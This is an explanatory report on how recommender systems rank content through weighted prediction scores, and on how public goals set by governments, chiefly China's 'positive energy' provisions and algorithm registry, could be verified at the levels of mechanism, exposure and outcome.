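# Aligning recommender systems to public goals: what governments ask for and how it can be tested

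## How a recommender is steered, and what a test has to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how that user will respond. Recommenders choose what appears on the main screens of TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and they also pick songs, news stories, job adverts and products in online shops. The company that runs a recommender decides its aim. On social media the aim has usually been engagement, measured by clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time, which are easy to count and suit a business that sells advertising.

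Governments have begun to ask recommender systems to serve public goals, meaning outcomes that a government or a law wants from recommendation, beyond what the company wants. China requires feeds to spread "positive energy", its official term for uplifting content that fits the values of the Communist Party and the state. European and American authorities want feeds to serve users' long-term wellbeing. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company has met such a goal, partly because a feed passes through several stages of software, and one stage can cancel the effect of a change made at the stage before.

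### How a feed is made

Meta's public page *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes how Facebook chooses posts to suggest from accounts a user may not follow. The system gathers part of the public content on Facebook, uses signals such as what the user has liked or watched to predict how they would respond to each item, and ranks the items by those predictions.

Gathering comes first because running a company's best model on every item would take too much computation. A lightweight filter cuts potentially millions of items to about 500, according to *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this filter should let through nearly everything the user might want, even if that includes some junk, because later stages can discard junk but cannot recover an item the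 filter removed.

The items that remain are called candidates. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, trace how X processed them, using the code that the company published in 2023. The system collected roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple statistical model reduced that number. A neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate the probability of each possible reaction: a reply, a repost, a like, a click on the author's profile or a complaint. Such estimates rest largely on how similar people reacted to similar posts.

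The system next combines the predictions into a single score and sorts by it. LinkedIn then applies "business logic" to the ranked list, according to *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026). Rules at this stage can, for instance, space out posts by the same author or hold a place for a particular item. The user sees the result and reacts, and the reactions become training data. LinkedIn trained its existing ranking model on three weeks of feed data and then updated it daily, using only posts that members had been shown.

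### The weighted score

The quantity that a recommender is built to make as large as possible is its objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, an account by Meta engineers of Instagram's feed, write it for a candidate c as

s(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c) + …

Each p is the predicted level of one response, often a probability, and each w is a weight that sets how much the response counts. (The version in use also multiplies some groups of terms together.)

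Suppose a recommender scores each video by adding the predicted chance that the user will finish it to w times the predicted chance that the user, if asked, would call it worth the time. Video A has chances of 0.6 and 0.2, so it scores 0.6 + 0.2w. Video B has chances of 0.4 and 0.5, so it scores 0.4 + 0.5w. With w at zero, A leads by 0.6 to 0.4. B overtakes A when 0.3w exceeds 0.2, which happens once w is greater than two thirds. At w = 1, B leads by 0.9 to 0.8, even though the videos and the user are the same.

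Li and Gao distinguish between predicting a reaction, which is a forecast that can be right or wrong, and setting the weights, which is the platform's judgment about what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like had a weight of 0.5, so one extra percentage point in the chance of a reply counted as much as 27 extra points in the chance of a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of 5.0.

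Chen and colleagues report that Instagram can add a new term to its score within hours, through a configuration change, and remove it just as quickly. But they also report that Instagram tunes its weights jointly, using software that tries out settings on live users and looks for those that raise a few headline metrics, so every new term disturbs the balance of the rest. A regulator therefore can't secure a ranking by fixing one weight, because only the ratio between weights affects the order. If a law fixed w at 1 in the example and the company then doubled the weight on finishing, A would score 1.4 and B 1.3, and A would rank first again even though the company had obeyed the law.

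### Engagement signals and explicit signals

The data the company records limits what the models can predict. An engagement signal is behaviour that the company treats as evidence of what a user wants. An explicit signal is something the user states on purpose, such as a survey answer, a chosen topic or a tap on "not interested". *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) adds a third source, the labels that paid raters attach to items. Behavioural data is many orders of magnitude more plentiful than survey answers or labels, which largely explains why it dominates.

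Some surveys ask about a single item. Others, which *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) calls user-level surveys, ask about a whole session or period, as YouTube does when it asks people to rate their experience that day. Answers about one item are easier to use in a score, because the score also concerns one item. But very few users answer, so the company has to guess what everyone else would have said.

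Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook predicts whether a video matches a viewer's interests. Facebook asked randomly chosen viewers to rate the match from one to five, then reduced their answers to yes or no. Engineers trained a small model to predict the answer, mostly from predictions about behaviour that the main ranker already produced. They used the model's output in the final score to raise likely matches modestly and lower unlikely ones. Precision, the share of videos flagged as matches that users also called matches, rose from 48.3% under the older rule of thumb to 63.2%. More than a third of flagged videos were still not matches according to users.

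Evidence is mixed on how much better predictions of survey answers from behaviour can get. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found a strong correlation between questionnaire answers and later behaviour. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, asked users how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen, and found that the answers shared little information with any of the usual engagement signals. The studies asked different questions and used different statistics, so both findings may well hold. If answers follow behaviour closely, a survey adds little to what the score already contains. If they do not, a survey adds a good deal, but behaviour is then a poor basis for predicting the answers of the many people who were never asked.

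Taps on "not interested" escape part of this problem, since any user can give them at any time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to the predicted chance of such negative feedback, but warned that platforms adjust their weights often. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an unofficial reading of X's public code by a user called Mick, the weight on "not interested" moved from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between. With changes this frequent, a weight reported to a regulator may be out of date before anyone reads it.

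### Where a government can act

A rule can bear on a feed at six points, and the two videos help to tell them apart.

- The weights. A rule could set a minimum for w, or forbid any weight at all on some reaction.
- The training signals. Without surveys there is no "worth the time" prediction for w to multiply, so a rule might oblige the company to ask users and train on their answers.
- The pool of candidates. Facebook already keeps posts that break its recommendation guidelines out of the pool for suggestions. If B never enters the pool, no weight can raise it.
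- Fixed slots. A rule can reserve a position, say the top one, for items from an approved list, whatever they score.
- User controls. Facebook's "show more" and "show less" buttons temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it. A control needs checking like anything else: Stray and colleagues cite research in which placebo controls, connected to nothing, made users more satisfied.
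- Limits on repetition. Most recommenders judge each item by the user's immediate response. A single diet video may do no harm where an endless stream of them could hurt someone with an eating disorder, and a score that looks at one video at a time cannot register the difference. One proposal that Stray and colleagues describe sets a penalty according to how much unhealthy content the most heavily exposed users receive.

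### Mechanism, exposure and outcome

Suppose a government orders a company to raise w from 0 to 1 so that people spend their time better, and the company later reports success. It could be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. A claim about mechanism is that the company changed w from 0 to 1 in its software. A claim about exposure is that users now see different things, in this case more videos like B and fewer like A. A claim about outcome is that something in people's lives changed, for example that they regret less of the time they spend on the app.

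The mechanism can change without changing exposure or outcome. In the example, the model predicted 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. If a worse model, trained on too few survey answers, cannot distinguish the two and predicts 0.35 for both, A scores 0.6 + 0.35w and B scores 0.4 + 0.35w, so A leads by 0.2 at every value of w. The company has complied with the order and an inspector can confirm the new weight in the configuration, but the user sees the same screen as before.

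A model's errors can also change what users see. Suppose it predicts 0.5 for B when the true share of users who would call B worth the time is 0.2, the same as for A. At w = 1, B moves ahead of A. Exposure changes, but users finish fewer videos and are no better off by their own account.

In a simulation, Li and Gao found that changing a ranker's weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts, and sometimes widened it. They rebuilt X's ranker, calibrated it on posts from the 2024 American election, and classified posts by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Among posts with equal total engagement, replies made up an average of 33.0% of engagement for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for high-credibility ones, so extra weight on replies should have favoured the credible posts. Li and Gao attribute the weak effect to the ranker adding predicted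 reactions together, which lets enough likes and reposts make up for missing replies. Holding back a post's score until its predicted replies and quotes passed a threshold worked better. The audience was simulated, and real users might react to the new feed in ways the model leaves out. Even so, the result is a persuasive reason not to assume that changing the weights will change the feed.

Exposure can also shift when the mechanism stays the same. An election or a war changes what people post, which changes what appears in the feed. Counting items before and after a rule took effect cannot by itself show whether a shift came from the mechanism or from what people posted.

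### Measures that stand in for the goal

Engineers have to steer a recommender by something they can record, because it cannot compute "time well spent" or "a healthier society". Stray and colleagues observe that most metrics are proxies for what people care about. A metric tends to become a worse proxy once it has consequences, an effect known as Goodhart's law. In their example, when school test scores decide which pupils advance, teachers teach to the test and the scores become a less accurate measure of learning.

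On Instagram, Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a viewer will like a post and that viewer's past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. People also engage with posts that annoy them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared their answers with their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

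Replacing engagement with a survey still leaves the recommender relying on substitutes for the goal. In the two-video score, the goal is a life with less wasted time, the survey answer stands in for that goal, and the prediction stands in for the answer. Either substitute can fail separately. Sorting videos by predicted answer makes prediction errors worse, because among videos of equal worth, the ones the model overrates rise to the top. Stray and colleagues therefore want companies to keep checking predictions against new survey answers.

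The link between answer and goal is harder to check. Bakhshi and colleagues collected 76,263 responses to the question "Was this video worth your time?" and found that they did not help predict who would come back the next day. Accuracy was 78.0% with or without them, while answers to the question about returning raised it to 83.0%. "Worth your time" may be a useless question, but it seems at least as likely that a worthwhile video and a reason to open the app tomorrow are different things. Someone who cannot put the phone down may truthfully answer "very likely" when asked about returning. If so, a company that selects its survey questions by how well they predict return will discard the one nearer to the public goal. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results, from next-day returns and a 14-day trial, do not establish effects on users' longer-run value.

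Creators also adapt to the weights. If replies count heavily, they write posts designed to attract replies. According to Mick's reading, X has begun to label such posts so that their predicted replies no longer count. A government's target could be gamed too. If officials counted uplifting items in the feed, a company could meet the target with items that everyone scrolls past.

### Kinds of evidence

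A filing is a company's own description of its system, submitted to a regulator. Without other evidence, it supports a claim about how the system works only as far as the regulator trusts the company.

Published code lets outsiders read how a recommender works. In August 2026 X released its ranking code, its filters and the weights on its signals, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Readers still have to trust that the company's servers run the same code. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported. Even if the code matched, much would stay hidden. Earlier releases had preferences written into the code, where anyone could find them, but in the newer system they are inside a trained model, according to *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*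 from Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute.

Researchers can set up test accounts and record what the feed shows those accounts. This provides evidence about exposure, but only for artificial users. A company's internal records, such as configuration histories, logs of what the service displayed and results of its own trials, can document mechanism and exposure for real users if an outsider has access to them.

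A randomized experiment assigns people by chance to a changed or an unchanged feed. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the change. This is the most direct way to test a claim about an outcome, provided the researchers measure that outcome. For example, an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, summarized by Nature Asia, measured political opinions. Companies run such experiments constantly but often stop them after days or weeks. KGI's *Better Feeds*, a set of proposals from an expert group at Georgetown University, asks companies to withhold changes from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group, for twelve months or more.

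## China's rule that feeds must spread "positive energy"

Since 1 March 2022, China has required companies that recommend content by algorithm to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The phrase is in Article 6 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), issued jointly by four government bodies and translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project. The Provisions also forbid models that lead users into addiction and require companies to let people turn personalization off. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes the rules as combining duties to intervene in recommendations, new rights for users and protections for gig workers. The rules therefore contain both political goals, about what the state wants people to see, and protective goals, about harm to users, and a company could meet one kind while failing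 the other.

### From slogan to legal duty

"Positive energy" (*zheng nengliang*) began as a catchphrase on the Chinese internet for anything uplifting or hopeful. The state adopted it in 2013, according to *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos* (Lu and Pan, 2022). Xi Jinping has since used it in speeches to promote patriotism, moral conduct and support for the official ideology. "Mainstream values", the phrase that usually goes with it, means the values the Communist Party endorses, whether or not most people share them.

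Platforms adopted the slogan before any rule on algorithms required it. In a study of Douyin, Chen, Valdovinos Kaye and Zeng report that by June 2018 more than 500 government accounts had promoted positive energy on the app, in videos that drew over 1.6 billion views. Douyin had also created a trending section called Positive Energy. The company had reason to cooperate. The government had accused several platforms of spreading "vulgarity", which it treats as the opposite of positive energy, and had permanently shut some of them down.

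In 2019 Xi called for mainstream values to steer algorithms. That September the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on what it called the online information content ecosystem. According to China Media Project (2020), a research group that follows Chinese media policy, the final version of December 2019 changed little, though the regulator removed the specific fines for serious violations. Article 5 listed seven kinds of content that people should be encouraged to post, starting with Xi Jinping Thought and the Party's policies, followed by economic achievements, socialist core values, answers to public concerns and China's image abroad, and ending with a catch-all for content that shows taste and responsibility and promotes unity and stability. An unnamed CAC official said the rules "clarify the concrete scope" of positive energy.

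The regulator also named places for such content, including home pages, pop-up windows, lists of popular searches and recommendations, online games and software skins, as Yin (2020) reported in *China’s New Cyber Rules Tells Website Operators to Showcase Politically Acceptable Content*. The rule's wording was softer than that headline suggests. In Hao's translation, *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, platforms are "encouraged" to show the seven kinds of content in these places, but they must not show "adverse" content there, such as gossip, gore or exaggerated headlines. Another article required personalized recommendation models to meet these requirements, which left it unclear how a model could be obliged to follow an encouragement. The 2022 Provisions removed this ambiguity by stating that platforms "shall" present content that fits mainstream values.

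### What the articles ask for

Article 6 states the general duty to uphold mainstream values and spread positive energy. Article 11 applies this duty to front pages, hot search terms, selected topics, topic lists and pop-up windows. It also requires a mechanism for manual intervention, so the regulator expects people to step in when the software does not produce the desired result. Article 10 forbids companies from recording harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommending content based on them.

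Article 14 bars companies from using algorithms to manipulate topic lists or control hot searches to influence public opinion. Because Article 11 requires companies to promote official values in those same lists, Article 14 in effect bars them from manipulating the lists for their own purposes. If Douyin's staff moved a topic up by hand, that fact alone would not show whether the company had broken the rules or followed them.

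Article 8, the first of the protective duties, requires companies to check their models, data and results regularly, and bars them from setting up models that lead users to addiction or excessive spending. It does not define addiction or limit time or use, so each company has to decide what to check for. Article 12 encourages companies to break up runs of similar items but does not require it. This resembles the limits on repetition that some Western researchers propose. (DigiChina translates the article's term *quchong* as "content de-weighting", but here it would normally mean removing duplicates, which also fits better with the "scattering" that follows.)

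Article 18 requires companies to offer products suited to minors and bans them from using recommendations to get minors addicted to the internet. Companies also may not push content that could lead minors to copy unsafe conduct or violate "social morals", so even the protection of children depends partly on official judgment about values.

Under Article 17, users must have an option that does not target their personal characteristics, or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. They must also be able to delete the tags a company has given them. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a Chinese article translated by the American think tank CSIS, called the rules a world first but predicted difficulties in applying them. Within weeks, Li (2022) complained in *Regulation on algorithms must have teeth*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, that most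 app operators had put the switch deep in their privacy and advertising settings. Article 17 does not let users opt out of positive energy, however easy the switch is to find. With personalization off, they still see the front page and the hot-search list, and Article 11 applies to both.

On paper, the rules that protect users carry heavier penalties. If a company breaches the articles on addiction and the off-switch, officials can issue a warning and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend updates and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for ByteDance, Douyin's owner. The Provisions set no fine of their own for breaches of Article 6, Article 11 or the article on minors, and refer officials to other laws instead. But the 2020 rules let regulators summon and warn a platform whose recommendation model falls short and, in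 serious cases, suspend its updates. Even without a fine, a company that has watched the government close its competitors is unlikely to take Article 6 lightly. Companies must also file details of their algorithms with the state and undergo security assessments.

### Whether software can apply the idea

The regulator defines positive energy, but a company has to recognize it in each video. The company could label such videos, give the label a weight in the ranking score, or reserve places on the screen for them.

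Some videos are easy to label as positive energy, but it is hard to write a definition that works for all of them. Lu and Pan give two examples of positive-energy topics from Douyin: a delivery man who saved six people who had fainted, and "I love everything about my mother". Neither has anything to do with the Party. Four native speakers of Chinese sorted 9,946 trending topics into categories from the text alone, and largely agreed with one another. But Lu and Pan counted a topic as positive energy only if it had no link to the regime, and put a story about a model official under propaganda. The regulator's list, by contrast, puts the Party's own message first. The choice of definition makes a large difference to any count. Among the trending videos that state accounts posted, 8.1% were positive energy by the researchers' definition and another 33.7% were propaganda. The combined 41.8% doesn't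 match the official category either, because the propaganda group included notices of road closures and stories that put foreign countries in a bad light.

Once a company has a label, it can train a model to predict that label and add the prediction to the ranking score, as with the "worth the time" prediction in the two-video example. The Provisions don't set a weight for this prediction or a minimum share of the feed for such content, so an official who saw a company's weight would have no standard to compare it with.

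Reserving places is simpler because an employee can put an approved topic on Douyin's list of 50 trending topics without predicting anything, and anyone who opens the page can see it. Article 11 suits this method best, since it names locations on the screen and calls for manual intervention. A company could comply fully with the article without changing how it ranks its main feed.

### What platforms have done

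Most of the documented measures are of this visible kind. Besides running its Positive Energy section, Douyin worked with the Ministry of Public Security in 2018 to promote a topic saluting the police and army. In 2019, government departments and official media promoted a topic called "Red Memory" for the Party's anniversary. From 2018 the CAC helped Douyin set up accounts for official media and local governments, and by June 2020 the government counted 25,313 such accounts. Douyin has also trained the people who run them to attract and keep an audience, according to *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, a summary from Stanford's centre on China's economy and institutions (SCCEI).

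Much less is known about the weights in the main feed. Some evidence comes from Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video. For *Manufacturing “positive energy” out of contingency and misunderstanding* (2024), Zifeng Chen interviewed 33 vloggers and former platform employees. Vloggers believed that an algorithm for positive energy judged their work. Chen treats this belief as one of several misunderstandings between officials, platforms and creators. In a summary published by the London School of Economics, she says vloggers imagined this algorithm as all-powerful while they searched for a kind of positivity that was both politically acceptable and profitable.

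If Chen is right, people changed what they filmed because they believed in a ranking term that did not exist. The available videos could then have moved toward official taste while the ranker stayed the same, and a researcher who measured only the feed might wrongly attribute the shift to the algorithm. Interviews with former staff cannot rule out that Kuaishou added such a term later, or that Douyin uses one.

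### What researchers have measured

Lu and Pan made the first large count. They recorded the topics on Douyin's Trending page every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and later collected the 50,813 videos attached to them. They left out videos about Covid-19, which would have raised the number of official posts, but found that including them did not change the results.

| Who posted the video | Share of trending videos |
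|---|---|
| State and Party accounts, including official media | 42.5% |
| Ordinary users | 30.8% |
| Celebrities | 14.7% |
| Non-state media | 12.0% |

State accounts clearly had a large presence on the page, but the reason is harder to establish. Lu and Pan note that Douyin may list topics at the government's request, so a topic's place on the page does not prove that it was popular. They tried to isolate requested topics by looking at those that only state accounts had covered. Propaganda made up 49.8% of the videos from government and Party accounts in this group, compared with 45.3% across all topics. But the group also included "Electric car helmets increase in price", a topic the government seems unlikely to have requested. State media may have been the only outlets interested in the story. The method therefore cannot distinguish popular topics from requested ones, or show whether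 an employee or an algorithm chose them. The count also leaves out the personalized feed that opens when a user starts Douyin, because the page is a shared list.

A third explanation is the volume of state video. *Decentralized propaganda in the era of digital media* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than five million videos that over 18,000 state-affiliated accounts posted on Douyin between June 2020 and June 2021, or about 14,000 a day. Police and other public security bodies ran about a third of the accounts. According to SCCEI's summary, 21% of the state accounts' videos showed moral behaviour and civic virtue, 11% nationalism and 8% the Party line, while 25% were entertainment or something similar. Among trending videos from other accounts, 86% were entertaining or sensational.

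The civic-virtue videos are closest to what most people would call positive energy. Local governments made many of them, and local videos drew more likes, shares and comments than those from the central authorities. A ranker optimized only for engagement might therefore promote a good deal of positive energy without any rule requiring it. Lu, Pan and colleagues also doubt that controlling the algorithm would be enough, because users who got the same official videos as everyone else would swipe past them or leave. That seems plausible, but testing it would require Douyin's records of what users skipped.

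*Recommending the State* (Lu, Liu and Zhou, 2026) examines recommendation more directly. It covers Bilibili, a video site dominated by entertainment, so its results do not describe Douyin. Bruns (2026) describes the method in *Impacts of Social Media Algorithms on The Amplification of Chinese State Propaganda*, a report written during the researchers' conference talk in June. For 91 days, the researchers recorded the top 100 trending videos every hour, along with the top ten videos that Bilibili recommended next. They also collected the videos of 195 state accounts and 193 matched non-state accounts. After a trending video from a state account, more than 80% of the recommendations were also from state accounts. The share was lower after entertainment videos than after political ones.

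Lu, Liu and Zhou then simulated a viewer who keeps following the recommendations. A viewer who started with state news and politics mostly stayed there, even after many steps. One who started with state entertainment reached other content sooner, and recommendations became varied faster still for one who started with non-state videos. They conclude that Bilibili systematically reinforces state content while leaving room for its commercial interests.

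This is better evidence about recommendation than a count of a trending page, but it does not show that the recommender favours the state. Recommenders usually suggest items similar to the one on screen. For news, those items will mostly be official, because Article 13 of the Provisions requires news services to hold a licence and lets them carry news only from a range of outlets set by the state. Even a ranker with no political setting would therefore follow state news with more state news. The weaker effect for entertainment fits this explanation, since private creators are free to compete there, but it also fits a platform that promotes politics on purpose. Matching the accounts makes the comparison fairer, but their videos can still differ. To detect a ranking bonus for state accounts, a researcher would need near-identical videos from both kinds of account, with similar early engagement,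 or access to Bilibili's own ranking records.

None of the three studies compares feeds before and after March 2022. The Douyin data end in June 2021, before the Provisions existed, and the Bilibili study compares types of account rather than periods. The three studies also measured what platforms showed or what state accounts posted, not whether viewers became more hopeful, more patriotic or less attached to their phones.

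### The case for the rule and the case against it

Defenders of the rule start from the premise that a recommender is never neutral. Kuaishou co-founder Su Hua once said that "the algorithm's values are people's values," a remark China Electronics News (2022) quoted shortly before the Provisions took effect. Zheng Hao, a commentator in the same article, concluded that algorithms should be "full of positive energy" and that regulation should put them in a "cage". He also wanted assessors to check fairness, transparency and minimal use of data, so his case was not only about ideology.

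A second argument concerns "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that show people only content matching their existing interests. In November 2024 the CAC gave technology companies three months to correct algorithms that create them (Lim, 2024, *Beijing's internet censors have a new target*). Not all Chinese commentators agree that algorithms are to blame. Zhang, in *algorithms are not the culprit behind a polarised public*, finds insufficient evidence that algorithms cause echo chambers and points out that platforms have their own reasons to try new content on users, who otherwise get bored. He also uses a field experiment by Chris Bail, a sociologist at Duke University, to question whether hearing both sides makes people more moderate.

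Even if cocoons are a real problem, promoting positive energy may not fix them. Making each user's feed more varied would expose people to new views. Showing all users more of the same approved material would not, though it would also interrupt a run of cat videos. The state has its own reason to promote approved material, because, as Lu, Pan and colleagues argue, scattered audiences are hard to reach with propaganda. To show that it was reducing cocoons, a regulator would have to report how varied each user's feed was, because an increase in official content would not show this.

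The main objection is that the state has made itself the judge of what is worth seeing. *China's good netizens*, from the German China research institute MERICS, says vague norms make people over-cautious, so they watch one another, adjust when the Party line changes and, as a last resort, censor themselves. In a comment published by Business Insider, the translators at China Law Translate called the conditions in the 2020 rules "distressingly vague and easily abused". Zifeng Chen's interviews give this some support. She found that regulation and economic pressure together led vloggers to see themselves as sellers rather than makers of culture, and made it harder for them to express real feeling or talk critically about social and political matters.

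Su's point does not answer this. Engagement ranking does reflect values, and ByteDance's engineers are no more entitled than officials to decide what a nation watches. But a user who dislikes one company's choices can move to another app, whereas Article 6 applies to all of them. The addiction rule is easier to defend because researchers can ask users how they feel about being unable to stop. The standard for positive energy is the regulator's opinion, so a user who finds the result dull or false cannot show that the goal has failed.

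### The position in late 2026

The demand has grown stronger. In December 2026 Zhuang Rongwen, who heads the CAC, published *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* in the Party journal *Qiushi*. Zhuang (2026) calls for platforms to play a larger part in spreading positive energy, and for a "positive energy action plan" as part of online propaganda. He wants the way platforms allocate traffic to keep improving and hot-search lists to be regulated further. He also states the purpose of the political goal unusually plainly, repeating Xi's November 2025 warning to the Politburo that a Party which cannot pass the test of the internet cannot pass the test of staying in power for the long term.

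Zhuang's article also covers the protective goals. He names information cocoons, induced addiction and algorithmic bias as problems that come with recommendation, and he credits the regulator for a "one-click cocoon-breaking" function and a mode for minors. His evidence is mostly about quantity. He writes that one production made with the military's political department and the state broadcaster reached a circulation of more than 7.99 billion across all media. That total counts how often the production spread, without a comparison to what people would otherwise have watched. He gives no figures on how many people used the cocoon-breaking function or what their feeds looked like afterwards.

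The rules are becoming most specific for children. On 18 September 2026 the CAC published a draft regulation of 25 articles on protecting minors online, with comments open until 17 October, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026). The draft would require companies to treat age groups differently, and it covers the identification of young users, content review, algorithm management and the minors' mode. It would also bar companies from letting anyone under 16 host a livestream. An inspector could test that ban by trying to open a stream from a 15-year-old's account, but only if the app knows the user's real age. For this reason, Zhuang also calls for better identification of minors.

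## China's algorithm registry and what it can verify

The Provisions that tell companies to spread positive energy also require many of them to describe their algorithms in an online registry that the CAC runs. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, attributes the origin of these rules to officials' worry about Toutiao, a ByteDance news app whose algorithm threatened the Party's ability to choose which stories reached readers. The state has since extended the registry to deepfakes and other generative AI, and Sheehan calls it a cornerstone of how China governs the technology.

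### Who files, and what the form asks for

Article 24 covers recommendation services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning that they can shape what people think or get many people to act. The Provisions define neither phrase. A separate CAC rule includes forums, blogs, group chats, short video and livestreaming in this category. In *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, the Chinese lawyers Wang and Yang advise companies to assume that any service offering information to the public may qualify.

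The CAC's first published list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), contains 30 algorithms. Seventeen personalize recommendations, including Douyin's. The rest include Weibo's ranking of hot searches, the system that assigns Meituan's food orders to riders, and one that predicts when a parcel will arrive. By August 2024 the count had reached 448, in eight batches, according to Wang and Yang. Some larger totals in the news come from other lists. For instance, the 700 or more products in Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025) are generative AI models, which are filed separately.

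A company must file within 10 working days after launching its service. If the filed information changes, the company must update it within 10 working days. When the documents are complete, the regulator must accept them within 30 working days, issue a number and publish the filing. The company then displays the number in its app.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service* (Liu Tianlong, 2025) argues that it does not, because filing collects and archives information and does not directly grant or restrict anyone's rights. Liu also says that officials check the form of a submission rather than its substance. If so, the filing number on Douyin's settings page shows that ByteDance's paperwork was complete, but not that officials approved the algorithm.

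Guangzhou's city government tells companies to prepare four documents: a signed undertaking, an account of how they manage algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to publish. Companies also fill in an online form. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* describes the form's user manual screen by screen. Companies first enter details about themselves and their product, including the number of monthly users. They then give the algorithm's type, version and launch date, pick its use from a menu and describe it in up to 200 characters. They must also say whether the algorithm takes in biometric or identity data.

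The form has fields for the names and sources of training datasets. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) treats these fields as compulsory, while Pekingnology reports that a company can leave them blank. Two other sections cover the algorithm's "strategy" and its risks. A public goal would most naturally appear under strategy, since the Provisions use the same word for ways of intervening in a ranking, such as spacing out similar items. But the manual shows neither section, so outsiders don't know what companies have to enter there.

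The public sees only a short description of the algorithm's principle, operation, use and purpose, along with basic details such as its name. According to Liu, companies largely decide how much this description reveals. Only the regulator receives the self-assessment and the rest of the form. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies also hand over their code.

### Douyin's public filing

ByteDance registered Douyin's personalized recommendation algorithm in the first batch. The entry also covers Toutiao and Xigua Video, another ByteDance video app, so readers cannot tell from it whether the three apps rank content differently. The table is based on Pekingnology's translation of the entry.

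| What ByteDance declares | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The system uses data about the user's device, location and behaviour, including searches, downloads and purchases. | How much each kind of data matters |
| It screens a pool of candidates for content that may interest the user. | What decides which videos enter the pool |
| A deep-learning model estimates the chance that the user will interact with an item, mainly from past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and dislikes. | Which reactions it predicts, and the weight on each |
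| "Sorting, scattering, intervention" and other methods then act on the items before the user sees them. | Who intervenes, in favour of what, and how often |
| New behaviour retrains the model and updates the user's profile. | How ByteDance decides that a new version is better |
| To avoid an "information cocoon", each recommendation includes some categories the user has seldom watched, plus a random item. | The share of unfamiliar categories, and what the random item is drawn from |

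ByteDance comes closest to stating an objective when it promises content the user "may be more interested in" and then mentions "high-quality content", without defining quality. In the earlier example of two videos, a reader of this filing would learn that Douyin predicts how people will react to A and B, but could not work out which video comes first without the weights.

The filing does not mention positive energy, although Article 6 had required companies to spread it since March of that year. Perhaps Douyin's score has no term for it. Zifeng Chen found that vloggers on Kuaishou had wrongly imagined such a term there. Or the single word "intervention" may cover the duty, or ByteDance may have given the details only to the regulator. Tencent was a little more open. The regulator's list describes Tencent News as picking "quality" news for its headline section and ordering it through "intervention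 strategies", but does not explain what those strategies favour.

The random item is the most specific promise in Douyin's filing. An inspector could check it using the company's logs, but a researcher with a test account would struggle to, because a random video looks much like a poor recommendation.

Other filings are just as general. The public filing for Youku, Alibaba's video site, has a sentence about learning from users' browsing in real time that is almost identical to one in Douyin's. Weibo did give a formula for its hot-search list, which adds up how much people search for, discuss and spread a topic, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". Sheehan and Du point out that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed this. The formula also has no term for mainstream values, even though Article 11 requires companies to present them in hot searches.

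### What the regulator can demand

According to DigiChina's translation, the Provisions also require the same companies to carry out security assessments. The CAC, the police and other departments can conduct their own assessments and set deadlines for corrections. Companies must keep network records, cooperate with inspections and supply the technical help and data officials need. Read broadly, this would let an inspector ask ByteDance for Douyin's weights, its records of what users saw and the results of its internal trials. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, still listed filing and security assessment among companies' duties in April 2026.

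The fines for breaking the filing rules are small. A company that fails to file faces the same penalties as one that breaks the rule on addiction, including a fine of at most 100,000 yuan. A company that files false information loses its registration and, in a serious case, pays a fine in the same range. Losing access to customers would hurt a company more than these fines, and Wang and Yang report that the app stores of Huawei, Xiaomi and several other phone makers refuse generative AI apps without a filing. The stores had not extended this requirement to other kinds of algorithm.

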